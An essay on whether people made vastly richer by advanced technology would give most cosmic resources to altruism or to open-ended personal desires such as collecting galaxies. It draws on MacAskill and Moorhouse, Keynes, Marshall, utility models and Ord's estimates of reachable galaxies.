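# Linear and positional desires in a very wealthy future: why personal wants could absorb the resources of the cosmos

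## Why great wealth is expected to make people more generous

Writers on the long-term future often suppose that advanced technology, above all artificial intelligence, will make people far richer than anyone is now. One common expectation is that someone with millions of times the resources of a person alive today would run out of personal wants early and spend nearly everything left over on helping others or improving the world.

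A civilisation starting from Earth that learned to travel between galaxies could eventually reach billions of them. Cosmic resources, meaning all the matter and energy in those galaxies, far exceed what anyone needs for comfort. How people use them therefore depends on what they still want once they are comfortable.

### How wants fade

Economists describe the fading of wants as a fall in marginal utility, the extra satisfaction a person gets from one more unit of something. One pair of winter boots keeps a person's feet dry all season. A second pair is useful when the first is wet, but a tenth adds little. The wish for dry feet is a satiable preference, meaning that a limited amount of resources can meet it fully or almost fully.

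With a linear preference, by contrast, twice the resources are worth twice as much, however much the person already has. Someone who wants stray dogs to find homes may care about the fiftieth dog as much as the first. If each dog costs the same to house, the last hundred pounds they give the shelter will satisfy them as much as the first hundred.

Many wants weaken as they are met but never stop completely. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on conflict and cooperation between rival actors, gives the example of a person whose satisfaction grows logarithmically with wealth. Each doubling adds the same amount of satisfaction, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. More money always adds something, but the richer person needs about a thousand extra dollars to gain as much as the poorer one gains from one.

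Preferences also differ in whom they are about. A self-interested preference concerns one's own life, possessions or standing, such as wanting a bigger kitchen. An altruistic preference is for others to fare well or for the world to be good, whoever brings it about. For example, a donor who wants the local hospital to have a new wing, and would be just as pleased if a stranger paid for it, has an altruistic preference, while one who mainly wants their own name over the door has a self-interested preference.

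These definitions allow a self-interested preference to be linear and an altruistic one to be satiable. The case for expecting the very rich to be generous therefore rests on the empirical claim that people's personal wants mostly weaken quickly as they get richer, while their altruistic ones mostly do not.

### The abundance argument

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse present the case that great wealth will make people more generous, and then criticise it, in *Convergence and Compromise* (August 2025). The essay, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to make the long-term future go well, is about whether people will deliberately steer towards a future that captures most of the value it could have. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such futures are a narrow target that a civilisation is unlikely to hit unless at least some people aim at it. Great wealth seems to offer hope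 because it might turn people's attention to that target. They expect technological progress and the automation of the economy to make those who decide how society goes "millions or even billions of times richer" than people are today.

The expectation rests on most people having both self-interested and altruistic preferences. While resources are scarce, they spend mainly on themselves, since they value food, shelter and some comfort more than anything they could buy for strangers. As they get richer, each further personal purchase adds less, while the value they see in a gift falls slowly or not at all. Beyond some level of wealth, giving away an extra unit of resources satisfies their preferences overall more than spending it on themselves.

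Suppose the value of personal spending follows the logarithmic curve, and someone with $100,000 values a dollar spent on themselves a thousand times as much as a dollar given away. If the value they see in giving never fades, the two dollars will be worth the same to them once they have $100 million to spend. If their fortune then grows to $100 billion, they will keep the $100 million and give away the other 99.9%. A person who cared ten times less about others would start giving at $1 billion, and would still give away 99% of a $100 billion fortune. In setting out the argument, MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore say that even a weak preference to promote the good is enough to direct almost all of a sufficiently large fortune. In a footnote to *Convergence and Compromise*, they express this as a quasilinear utility function, with diminishing returns to personal consumption and constant returns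 to altruistic spending.

The argument assumes that people's budgets grow while their preferences stay the same, so it does not require anyone to become kinder. This makes it more robust than a hope that prosperity improves people's characters, and is probably a large part of its appeal.

However, the abundance argument extends to other galaxies only if at least some people want something open-ended for the world, such as more happy lives, without any number being enough. Someone who wants to help stray dogs has a linear preference only as long as there are strays. In a world where everybody is millions of times richer, most of the people whom a donor today would want to help will no longer need it, so a wish to relieve poverty will be easy to satisfy. In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a possible outlook on which things are about as good as they can get once oneself, one's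 friends and one's family live good lives and the future is not abjectly bad. A person with that outlook would run out of personal and altruistic wants at roughly the same time, and the abundance argument does not cover what they would do with the rest of their wealth.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that if people deliberately decide how to use cosmic resources, they will devote most of them to whichever preferences fade most slowly. Their main objection is that those preferences need not be altruistic. Someone might want ever more galaxies as a collector wants stamps, or want more of them than a rival has.

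The objection uses the same mechanism as the argument it answers. If a weak desire to do good can come to direct nearly all of a fortune because it does not fade as wealth grows, so can a weak desire to own things. The authors also mention preferences that are neither selfish nor aimed at the good as such, such as attachment to an ideology that its holder has no interest in re-examining. They still think abundance gives some reason to expect altruistic spending to take a larger share than it does now, though they note that the giving of present-day billionaires is weak evidence against even that. But they reject the inference from a larger share to most of the total.

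### Keynes on absolute and relative needs

The economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) had made much the same distinction between wants ninety-five years earlier, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. Writing at the start of the Great Depression, he predicted that the standard of life in what he called progressive countries would be four to eight times higher within a century. He asked what people would do if they were, on average, eight times better off.

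Keynes divided needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs whatever the situation of those around them, but feel relative needs only if meeting them "lifts us above" other people. He thought absolute needs might be met fairly soon, in the sense that people would prefer to put their further energies into non-economic purposes. He was much less confident about relative needs. The desire for superiority "may indeed be insatiable", he wrote, because such needs rise with the general level of wealth. Relative needs of this kind are now called positional desires, meaning desires to have more than others or to rank above them, whatever the absolute amount.

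Keynes's conclusion nevertheless rests on absolute needs alone. He thought that, barring important wars and a large rise in population, the economic problem could be solved, or nearly so, within a hundred years. On the desire for superiority, he offered only a forecast about morals. Once piling up wealth no longer served a social purpose, people would be free to see the love of money as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". Many would still pursue wealth blindly, but the rest would no longer have to applaud them. He has a point, since rich people who want admiration have one less reason to get richer if wealth stops bringing it. But people who want to rank above others can compete in something else, and Keynes gave no reason to think that the desire itself would weaken. He called the wealthy classes of 1930 an advance guard for everyone else and found the way they used their freedom depressing,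 but he felt sure that others would do better with a little more experience.

Keynes's essay also contains a brief version of the abundance argument. He wrote that it would remain reasonable to be "economically purposive for others" after it had stopped being reasonable for oneself. Keynes was describing what it would make sense to do, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse are asking what people will in fact do, and a person can easily have a good reason to give without much desire to do so.

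Keynes's essay explains why people who have enough would work less, but not what they would do with property they don't need. He was thinking mainly about effort. In his future, people whose needs are met work less (he suggested a fifteen-hour week), so the goods they might have earned are never produced. If machines do the work, the resources exist whether or not anyone strives for them, and an owner who wants nothing more must still leave them idle, sell them or give them away.

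The other difference is that Keynes's two classes of needs leave out an important case. He thought that absolute needs could be met and that relative needs perhaps could not. But someone who wants to collect galaxies the way others collect stamps wants more of them regardless of what anyone else owns, so the need is absolute in Keynes's sense, yet it can never be satisfied. Such a want could pass for an eccentricity at eight times the income of 1930, but it deserves more attention when billions of galaxies are available.

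### How much there would be to divide

The expansion of space is speeding up, so even a light signal sent today would never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) puts that limit at 16.5 billion light years, measured by where galaxies are now. He estimates that the sphere inside it contains about 20 billion galaxies (17.5 billion before rounding to reflect uncertainty) and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. These numbers assume that dark energy, the unknown form of energy behind the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Ord says this is the most widely accepted model but not settled science.

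The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026. An equal division would give each person now alive about 2.4 galaxies, containing between 120 billion and 12 trillion stars. At the Bureau's projected population peak of 10.6 billion, in 2092, the share would be about 1.9 galaxies. An equal division is only a yardstick, since nobody has shown that resources would be shared equally.

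Light speed is an upper limit that real spacecraft would not reach. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated how far self-copying probes could get if a civilisation launched them at various speeds and let them coast. Their results are below Ord's figure, with the shares calculated for 8.2 billion people.

| Speed | Galaxies within reach | Equal share |
|---|---|---|
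| Light speed (Ord) | 20 billion | 2.4 galaxies per person |
| 99% of light speed (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 4.13 billion | 1 galaxy for every 2 people |
| 80% of light speed (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 762 million | 1 galaxy for every 11 people |
| 50% of light speed (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 116 million | 1 galaxy for every 71 people |

The drop is steep partly because a coasting probe loses speed as space expands. Ord instead considers craft that stop along the way and accelerate again. At half the speed of light, these would cover half the maximum distance and so an eighth of the volume, or about 2.5 billion galaxies by his count, more than twenty times the coasting figure. The galaxy counts also differ because Armstrong and Sandberg include only bright galaxies. On any of these assumptions, each person's share is enormous by present standards.

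"2.4 galaxies" makes each person's share sound slightly larger than it is, because most galaxies are much fainter than the Milky Way. Ord estimates the power of all the starlight in the reachable region at about 4×10⁴⁶ watts, so one person's equal share would be roughly an eighth of the Milky Way's output. He also points out that 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that collecting it may be impossible.

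Even so, humanity now controls only about 12 trillion watts, by Ord's figure, while the Sun gives off about 4×10²⁶ watts. If everyone alive had a million times as much power as they have today, they would together use about one part in thirty million of the Sun's output. Power is a crude measure of wealth, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. People with satiable wants, even very expensive ones, could meet them without leaving the solar system. Only a want that keeps growing far beyond that point would give anyone a use for a second star.

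## How a growing budget is divided between competing desires

Whether a growing fortune goes to other people or to more things for its owner depends on how quickly each of the owner's desires fades as it is satisfied. Economists' standard rule for dividing a budget between desires gives sharply different results depending on how those desires fade.

### The equal-margins rule

Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), explained the rule with a housewife dividing a limited amount of yarn between socks and vests. She has made too many vests if the last yarn she used on them would have done more good as socks. The division is right when the last bundle of yarn in each use does equal good. Marshall applied the same reasoning to money, writing that good managers arrange their spending so that the last shilling spent on each item in the household budget has the same marginal utility.

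Suppose someone gets three units of satisfaction from the last dollar they spend on clothes and two from the last dollar they spend on travel. They gain one unit by moving a dollar from travel to clothes. As they move more, the marginal utility of clothes falls and that of travel rises, until the two are equal and moving more gains them nothing.

The exception is that a person spends nothing on a desire if its first dollar would yield less than the last dollar of their budget yields when spent on another desire. *Utility Maximization* (2022), a set of economics lecture notes, gives the example of a buyer with a budget of 6 and a utility of ln(x) + y, where ln is the natural logarithm. A unit of x costs 1 and a unit of y costs 10. Getting the same yield from the last dollar spent on each would require buying 10 units of x and −0.4 units of y. Nobody can buy a negative amount, so the buyer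 spends everything on x.

### A fading desire and a linear one

Let x be the dollars a person spends on themselves and y the dollars they give away, and suppose their utility is

U = ln(x) + y/1,000,000.

The marginal utility of personal spending is 1/x, where x is the number of dollars the person spends on themselves, so it falls as x grows. The marginal utility of giving is always 1/1,000,000. The two are equal when x is $1 million, so the person spends their first $1 million on themselves and gives away the rest. With $100,000 they give 0%, because the last dollar they spend on themselves is still worth ten times as much to them as a dollar given away. With $2 million they give 50%, and with $1 billion they give 99.9%.

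MacAskill and Moorhouse used this quasilinear form to express the abundance argument. A weaker altruistic desire would only raise the budget at which giving starts.

The share of wealth that people give away depends on how much each person has. Ten people with $2 million each would give away $10 million in total, while one person with all $20 million would give away $19 million. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, an essay on things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, makes the general point that without coordination, spreading the same resources among more people can lower the total they give, because each has personal wants to meet first.

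The model oversimplifies by grouping all personal wants together as x. Marshall thought that each want has a limit but that the variety of wants is endless. If getting richer keeps introducing people to new wants, their personal spending as a whole will taper off more slowly than their spending on any one thing. Forethought also expects advanced technology to give people more scope to spend money on themselves. New wants of this kind would delay the start of giving, but would prevent it only if they kept the marginal utility of personal spending permanently above that of giving.

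### Two desires that fade at different speeds

Nearly all of a large fortune can go to one desire even if that desire is not linear. Suppose the marginal utility of x is 1/x² and that of y is k/√y, where k measures how strong the desire for y is. Both fall as spending rises, but the second falls more slowly. Setting them equal gives √y = kx², and therefore

y = k²x⁴.

Whenever spending on x doubles, spending on y goes up sixteenfold. If k is 1/100 and both amounts are measured in units of $10,000, someone with $110,000 spends $100,000 on x and $10,000 on y, which is 9% of the budget. Someone with $101 million spends $1 million on x and $100 million on y, which is 99%. The marginal utility of y is a hundredth of what it was for the poorer person, but y takes a larger share because its marginal utility falls more slowly than that of x as spending rises.

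How rich a person must be before one desire takes most of their budget depends on how different the rates are at which the two marginal utilities fall. If the marginal utilities are 1/x and k/y^0.9, they fall at nearly the same rate. Someone who starts by dividing their money equally would have to become 5.5 billion times richer before 91% of it went to y. An argument about what happens as wealth grows without limit may therefore be correct but not apply at any level of wealth that people will reach.

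The desire that fades more slowly can also be a personal one. Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), used this mechanism to explain why Americans spend a growing share of their resources on health. In their basic model, lifetime satisfaction is years lived multiplied by satisfaction per year. Extra consumption within a year adds less and less satisfaction, but an extra year of life adds a whole year's worth, so it makes sense for people to spend a larger share on living longer as they get richer. The health share rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000, and the model's projections typically exceed 30% by the middle of this century. In an earlier draft, Hall and Jones wrote that the mechanism could in principle push the share towards 100% if incomes kept growing.

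The rise in health spending's share of gross domestic product has since slowed. According to CMS's *Historical* series, the official US accounts, the share was 18.0% in 2024, which the American Medical Association describes as similar to the shares of the past decade. This does not refute the model, because Hall and Jones say the share depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls compared with the returns to medical spending. If nobody could live beyond 100 at any price, they note, health spending would stop rising at that point. How fast a desire fades therefore depends partly on what money can buy. The model is limited as evidence about behaviour, because Hall and Jones calculated how much it would be best for society to spend, leaving aside the insurance arrangements that affect what Americans actually spend.

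### Two linear desires

Suppose a person gets 1.01 units of satisfaction from every dollar they spend on acquiring galaxies and 1.00 from every dollar they spend on improving the world, no matter how much they spend on either. Once they have met the wants that bring less satisfaction with each extra dollar, they will spend all their remaining money on galaxies. If the two numbers were swapped, they would spend all of it on improving the world. A 1% difference in satisfaction per dollar therefore determines where all the remaining money goes, however rich the person becomes.

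Forethought gives an example with much more lopsided weights. Satisfaction from "basics", such as food and shelter, is the square root of the dollars spent on them. Each dollar spent on "self-sims" (simulations of oneself) adds 0.025, and each dollar spent on "consensium" (a made-up name for something everybody values) adds five trillionths. The marginal utility of basics is 1/(2√x), where x is the dollars spent on them, and it falls to 0.025 at $400. Someone with $10,000 therefore spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on self-sims, and someone with $100 trillion also spends all but $400 on self-sims. Neither spends anything on consensium, although an agreement with enough other people could change that. Self-sims add five billion times as much satisfaction per dollar as consensium here, but someone acting alone would make the same choice if they added only 1.01 times as much.

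The abundance argument fails for a person who wants both galaxies and a better world. A weak altruistic desire can direct most of a fortune only if all the person's other desires fade as they get richer. If they also have a linear personal desire, they will spend nothing on altruism unless it is the stronger desire, dollar for dollar.

If the person in the first example had to spend their leftover money on improving the world instead of on galaxies, they would lose only about 1% of the satisfaction that money gives them, but the difference for everyone else could be enormous. Such a person's choice is also very hard to predict, because small changes in cost can reverse it. If improving the world became 2% cheaper while galaxies cost the same, they would spend all their leftover money on the world.

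A whole population's spending would be less erratic than one person's because people weigh their desires differently. The share of all leftover wealth that went to altruistic ends would equal the share owned by people whose altruistic desire was the stronger one.

The all-or-nothing result also depends on the two desires competing for the same resources and on their satisfactions adding up. A collector who wants only to own a galaxy might be glad to let happy people live in it. Someone else might enjoy their possessions only to the extent that the rest of the world is flourishing. For them, possessions and a good world would be what *Utility Maximization* calls perfect complements, like left and right shoes, and they would split their budget between the two in the same proportion however rich they became.

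### Fixed shares

There is a more common way to model people who always divide their money in the same proportions. Suppose utility is

U = 0.95 ln(x) + 0.05 ln(y).

The marginal utilities are 0.95/x for personal spending x and 0.05/y for giving y, which are equal when y is one nineteenth of x. Both fall in the same proportion as spending grows, so a person with these preferences, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, gives away 5% of their budget whatever its size. That is $5,000 out of $100,000, or $50 million out of $1 billion.

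Forethought thinks this pattern matches how people typically behave today. When donors learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than they had believed, they very rarely give a larger share of their income. That is some evidence for the model, but it shows how people respond to the price of doing good rather than to being richer. If the desire to do good is logarithmic, halving the price leaves donations unchanged whatever form personal desires take, because each dollar does twice as much good and each further unit of good is worth half as much to the donor. Personal desires might still fade faster than the desire to do good, and then the share people give would rise with wealth.

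Fixed shares can also come from bargaining between two parts of one person. Forethought imagines one part that cares only about goods particular to that person and another that cares only about goods everyone values. They strike a Nash bargain, which maximizes the product of their gains, measured against spending nothing on either. If each part's satisfaction is proportional to the money it gets, the best division is half each, whether the budget is $100 or $100 million. With $100, an equal split gives a product of 50 × 50 = 2,500, while a 60–40 split gives only 2,400. If one part has more bargaining power, the shares are unequal but still do not change with wealth.

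Forethought points out that the result depends on both parts having utility functions of the same form. If satisfaction from personal spending is logarithmic and satisfaction from shared goods is linear, the share going to shared goods rises with wealth, though it can rise quite slowly. Suppose personal spending of x gives a satisfaction of ln(x/$1,000), which is zero at $1,000. A person with about $560,000 would then put 82% towards shared goods, while one with $14.8 billion would put in 93% and keep about $1 billion for personal spending. Personal spending continues to rise with wealth here, whereas under quasilinear utility it stops growing.

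Under the bargaining model, the person's generous side cares only about how much this person gives, not how much good is done in total, so its preference is no longer purely altruistic. Someone who always gives 5% because part of them insists on it may mainly want to be a person who gives.

### Why altruistic preferences might be close to linear

The abundance argument depends on altruistic desires that fade slowly or not at all. Forethought gives two theoretical reasons to expect such desires. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), a Forethought paper on how much of the possible future would count as close to ideal, explains them more fully.

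One argument for linear value comes from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes containing different numbers of people. Many people find it natural that the value of creating happy lives here should not depend on how many there are in distant galaxies or were in the distant past, a property philosophers call separability. For example, a couple deciding whether to have a child do not seem to need to know how many people lived in ancient Egypt. They would need to know if each happy life were worth less the more of them there had already been. Separability therefore requires the billionth happy life to add as much value as the first, which makes total value proportional to the number of lives. According to Forethought, the only separable views that meet some standard technical conditions are linear in population size at a given level of wellbeing.

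People can reject separability. Someone who values variety may think a second galaxy of happy people adds less if their lives closely resemble those in the first. That person's wish to improve the world would weaken as the universe filled up.

The other reason applies even to people like that. Any short enough piece of a smooth curve looks almost straight. Suppose the value of the universe rises with the logarithm of all the good in it, and the rest of the universe contains a thousand times as much good as humanity could ever add. Everything humanity could add would raise the total by only 0.1%, so the value of adding one more unit would fall by only about 0.1% between humanity's first contribution and its last. A single person can affect only an even shorter piece of the curve. Forethought argues that the whole universe is probably far larger than the observable part and very likely contains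 vast numbers of other civilisations, in which case humanity's contribution would be a tiny part of the total.

In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas reach a similar conclusion about many theories on which a population's value is not the sum of the values of its individual lives. Under certain conditions, including a large enough background population, these theories converge with additive ones, and so can also become linearly sensitive to changes in population. Tarsney and Thomas argue that real background populations may be large enough for this to matter in practice, noting that Earth alone has held quintillions of insects and other animals at any time in its recent history.

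However, the background makes no difference to people who care only about what humanity achieves. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. A person might care about what happens inside the bubble however many other bubbles there are. If a limited amount of good inside it is enough for them, their altruism can fade well before humanity runs out of galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such views have major problems as moral theories. They may be right, but people can have preferences that make poor moral theories. Someone who gives to a local hospital probably cares about the hospital, not about the total amount of good in the universe.

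These reasons make near-linear altruism plausible among people who reflect carefully and care about the universe as a whole, but they don't show how strong those people's altruistic preferences are. Strength hardly matters in the long run if all of a person's own wants have diminishing returns, but if one of them is also linear, how the person spends the money depends on the relative strength of the two preferences.

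### Which desires people have

The equal-margins rule assumes that a person's desires stay the same. Marshall attached a similar condition to his law that the marginal utility of a thing falls as a person gets more of it. He agreed that avarice and ambition are often insatiable, but did not count them as exceptions, because a man whose greed grows over time "is not the same at the beginning as at the end of it". The condition is reasonable for a household's yearly budget, but much more doubtful for people who become millions of times richer. A person might start out with quasilinear preferences and later come to want galaxies.

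Algebra can't show which of these preferences people have now, or would have then. Marshall believed that many people got more satisfaction from the mere feeling of owning things than from ordinary pleasures, and that they often enjoyed owning land so much that they paid too high a price to earn more than a very poor return. He separated enjoying ownership for its own sake from enjoying the distinction it brings, and thought that perhaps nobody knew themselves well enough to tell the two apart with certainty. The difference would matter a great deal with galaxies, because only people who want distinction need others to outdo.

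## Personal desires that grow in step with resources

The desire to own things for their own sake could be linear. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that desires for years of bliss, blissful copies of oneself, galaxies and shrines could work this way. Forethought's essay on moral public goods adds the desire for people who live by one's own culture. Neither essay gives more than about a sentence of explanation for why anyone would keep wanting more of these things.

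### What there is to count

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that some people might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000. The argument is that the two-thousandth year could feel just as good as the first. Hall and Jones used a similar idea in their model of health spending.

The obvious worry about a very long life is repetition. In *Optimism, Repetition, and Hopes for the Size of the Cosmos*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) imagines a goldfish that forgets everything after thirty seconds and swims round a ring-shaped pool every two minutes. On each lap it enjoys the same reeds and the same fellow fish as if they were new. Stopping the fish deprives it of something good, however many laps it has already done. Schwitzgebel is asking whether a universe that repeats exactly is better than one that happens once, but the argument applies equally well to one very long life.

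Schwitzgebel grants that the first lap may be special in a way that later laps spoil a little, so he favours diminishing returns over strict linearity. But he adds that the total still grows without limit if the value of another lap does not shrink towards zero. Suppose someone values the first year of bliss at 1 and later years less and less, but never below 0.1. Over millions of years, this person will choose almost exactly like someone who values every year at 0.1. A desire with diminishing returns can therefore be almost linear at the scale of galaxies.

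The goldfish enjoys every lap because it forgets, but a person who remembers the last ten thousand years may get bored and need new pleasures or a different memory. Staying alive also takes very little energy, about 100 watts for a resting human body. Over a lifetime of 10 billion years, a star with the Sun's output gives off enough energy to power such a body for about 4×10³⁴ years, if someone could store it all. Wanting to live for an extremely long time therefore doesn't give a person any use for a second star unless they care about the years after that.

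Copies use up resources much faster because they can all live at once. One person's equal share of the reachable starlight would support about 5×10³⁴ copies at 100 watts each. Someone who regards a copy's life as their own might value 2,000 copies living for one year as much as one person living for 2,000 years. In a comment on *Stratified Utopia*, an essay on dividing the cosmos between everyday values and stranger ones, one reader imagines everybody staying on Earth while having millions of copies in space.

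Copies of a person might add no value beyond the first. Some people think that perfectly identical experiences are a single experience, so a second copy adds nothing. Others may value their own rarity, as buyers value the rarity of the *Mona Lisa*. Schwitzgebel remarks that if there were a billion *Mona Lisas*, presumably none would be worth much, though he wonders whether this is only a habit we learned from markets. He also argues that in an infinite universe every person already has infinitely many duplicates. Someone who merely wanted copies to exist would then have nothing left to buy, and only someone who wanted to create them personally would keep making more. Forethought mentions in a footnote that people might value only the simulations of themselves that they have brought about.

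Someone who collects galaxies cares about how many they own, whatever happens inside them. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe people who want more galaxies "just for their own sake, like collector's items". Such a collector might value each new galaxy as much as the last, because owning one does not make another any smaller or less beautiful. But galaxies resemble one another, so a collector who likes them for their variety could lose interest after a few thousand.

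Whether a desire for shrines keeps growing with resources depends on why the person wants them. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone who wants to see more and more shrines to their own image, knowing that the shrines benefit nobody else. If this person wants admiration, the desire should level off once everyone who might admire them has a shrine nearby. But someone who wants their face on as much of the universe as possible would value a shrine that nobody visits as much as any other.

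People who want their own culture to spread want more lives to be lived in the right way. If each such life is good in itself, they have as much reason to value the billionth as the first, just as a utilitarian does with happy lives. The wish is an old one. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Robin Hanson complains that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on a future of plenty has little to offer people from past civilisations, who wanted, among other things, "descendants as numerous as the stars in the sky". Those people could see only a few thousand stars, and it is unclear whether any of them would have wanted as many descendants as there are stars in the reachable universe, which has at least 10²¹. Someone who mainly fears that their culture will die out could stop expanding it much earlier, once it had enough settlements to be safe.

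### Galaxies as stamps

In his own summary of the essay, MacAskill compares people who want more galaxies to people who collect stamps. Someone can want galaxies without living in them or using their energy, just as a collector can want stamps without using them to post letters.

But many collectors want a particular set, and once they complete it, they have nothing left to buy. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a multi-millionaire who wants to own every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. They use the example to show how trade lets the buyer get most of the coins while controlling only a small fraction of the world's wealth. It is also an example of a strong desire that a modest fortune can nearly satisfy, though some coins are in museums and some owners won't sell.

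The marginal utility of each new coin may even rise as a collector nears a full set, because the last coin completes it. After that, marginal utility drops to zero, so the collector could seem insatiable for years and then want no more coins.

The size of a set matters more than whether it is finite. The reachable galaxies are a finite set, but a person who wanted to own all 20 billion would need all the cosmic resources. Someone who wanted only one galaxy of each shape could probably finish with a few dozen. Much stamp collecting is closer to this second case, since collectors who have one good example of a stamp often swap their duplicates. The number of galaxies such a collector wants depends on what they count as a duplicate. No two galaxies have their stars in the same places, so a fussy enough collector could count every galaxy as a new kind.

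An open-ended collector wants more items and has no list to complete. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Alice wants to own as many books as possible, while Bob values books because he finds it useful to be well-read. Alice will probably end up with far more books, including many she will never read. The stamp comparison supports the objection to the abundance argument if galaxy collectors are like Alice, but if they are like the coin buyer, it does so only when the set they want is enormous.

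### A bet on galaxies

A bet can help show whether someone's desire for galaxies is linear. Suppose a collector can swap their only galaxy for a 51% chance of two and a 49% chance of none. The standard theory of choice under risk weights the satisfaction from each outcome by its probability. For a linear collector, the bet is worth 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 galaxies, so they should take it. If satisfaction rises with the square root of the number of galaxies, the bet is worth 0.51 × 1.41 = 0.72, compared with 1 for keeping the galaxy. That collector would want at least a 71% chance of winning.

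A linear collector who wins has the same reason to stake both galaxies, and then all four. After ten rounds, they have a 1 in 840 chance of owning 1,024 galaxies and otherwise have none. After 34 rounds, they have about a 1 in 8.8 billion chance of owning 17 billion galaxies, which is most of what anyone could reach. Under the theory, they should prefer this gamble to keeping their one galaxy, because its average result is 1.96 galaxies.

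I doubt many people would agree to that. Some would refuse for fear of ending up with nothing to live on, so a fair version of the test would let them keep a comfortable home near the Sun and stake only their spare galaxies. Even then, some would refuse because they dislike risk itself. A test without chance avoids this problem. Would someone who already owned a thousand galaxies give up as much of something else for one more as they would have given up for their second? I suspect most people would say no to this too, but nobody has experience of owning even one galaxy.

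Accepting a bet is also very weak evidence of linear desires unless the stakes are a large part of the collection. A person with the square-root preference who owns 13 or more galaxies will risk one of them on the 51% bet, because the curve is almost straight over a change of one galaxy.

Refusing the large bets shows that a desire weakens as resources grow. This counts against literally linear personal desires, and so against the claim that personal desires could compete forever with a linear altruistic desire. But the abundance argument still fails if the owner's altruistic desires weaken faster than their personal ones.

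### Limits of attention

Many pleasures require the owner's time. Looking at each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies for one second would take 634 years. Someone who spent 80 years doing nothing else, not even sleeping, would see about an eighth of them. Forethought points out that people may one day decide what happens in galaxies they will never visit, and that what they can gain from such decisions is mostly moral or ideological rather than personal.

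A person who wants galaxies for the pleasure of looking at them has limited time to look. Longer lives would relax that limit, as would copies who could each enjoy part of the collection, but the person would still run out of time long before seeing every galaxy unless they also wanted more years or more copies without limit.

Alice's unread books are different, because she only wants to own them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses desire-satisfaction theories of wellbeing, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. On a simple version of the theory, Alice benefits from owning a book she wants to own, even if she forgets that she has it. She would also benefit from owning a galaxy she wanted to own, even if it were beyond the range of any telescope she will ever use.

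*AI Wellbeing* quotes a distinction between being disposed to try to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. A compulsive buyer may have the disposition without the attraction, and it is doubtful that another purchase does them any good. The distinction matters a great deal to whether the galaxies are worth anything to their owner, but it doesn't affect who gets them, because the disposition alone is enough to make someone pursue them.

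### Would people come to have such desires, and keep them?

MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that there is "nothing incoherent" about linear personal desires. In his summary, MacAskill goes slightly further, saying that people "could have (or develop)" desires that are nearly linear. Neither statement gives a probability. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with approximately linear preferences as among people in general. If one person in a hundred were an altruist, about nine in ten people with approximately linear preferences would want something else. But they might want to advance religious or political causes rather than satisfy personal desires, so we can infer little from the guess about how common collectors would be.

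*Stratified Utopia* argues instead that everyday values, such as partying at the weekend, the admiration of peers and raising children, mostly concern things near Earth and respond only weakly to large numbers. Distant galaxies would then be left to people with more exotic aims, including maximising total wellbeing. This account of everyday values fits most people's lives now. However, the author gives only a 45% chance to the premise that everyday and exotic values will be compatible in this way, which depends on everyday values remaining focused on things near Earth. One commenter objects that a person could extend ordinary human values to the rest of the universe and want vast numbers of happy, recognisably human descendants in distant superclusters.

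Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, suggests that advanced societies may generally have no incentive to colonise entire galaxies, because extra material resources benefit them less and less. That would help to explain why we see no sign of aliens. But this explanation works only if nearly every such society loses interest, since a single society with open-ended wants could spread a long way. We would also see no sign of aliens if there were none within range, so the lack of signs is weak evidence about what rich people will want.

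Reflection could strengthen or weaken linear personal desires. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that people who reflect with the help of superintelligent AI may become much more likely to adopt linear views. They mainly mean moral views, but a person who decides that a future year matters as much as this one may apply the same reasoning to their own years. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse also raise the hope that people would stop caring about personal identity if they thought about it for long enough. A wish for blissful copies of oneself might then become an equally open-ended but unselfish wish for blissful beings of any kind.

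People may also ignore what reflection would tell them. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe someone who is buying their partner a birthday present but suspects that, after countless years of ethical thought, they would spend the money on something else. Most people would buy the present anyway. *Stratified Utopia* quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who imagines an enhanced version of himself, "galaxy Joe", who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines and cannot explain why. The present-day Carlsmith feels drawn to a world of happy puppies instead. Similarly, a collector could ignore the news that a wiser self would be bored by galaxies, and a person with modest wants could refuse to become a collector.

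If people can modify their own minds, desires for things are more likely to survive than desires for the feeling of having them. A person who wants to feel satisfied could edit an insatiable desire so that one galaxy was enough, which would take far fewer resources than acquiring a billion. But a person who wants the galaxies themselves would have a reason to refuse that edit, because it would leave them with fewer. They might even remove their capacity for boredom so that they never stopped acquiring more.

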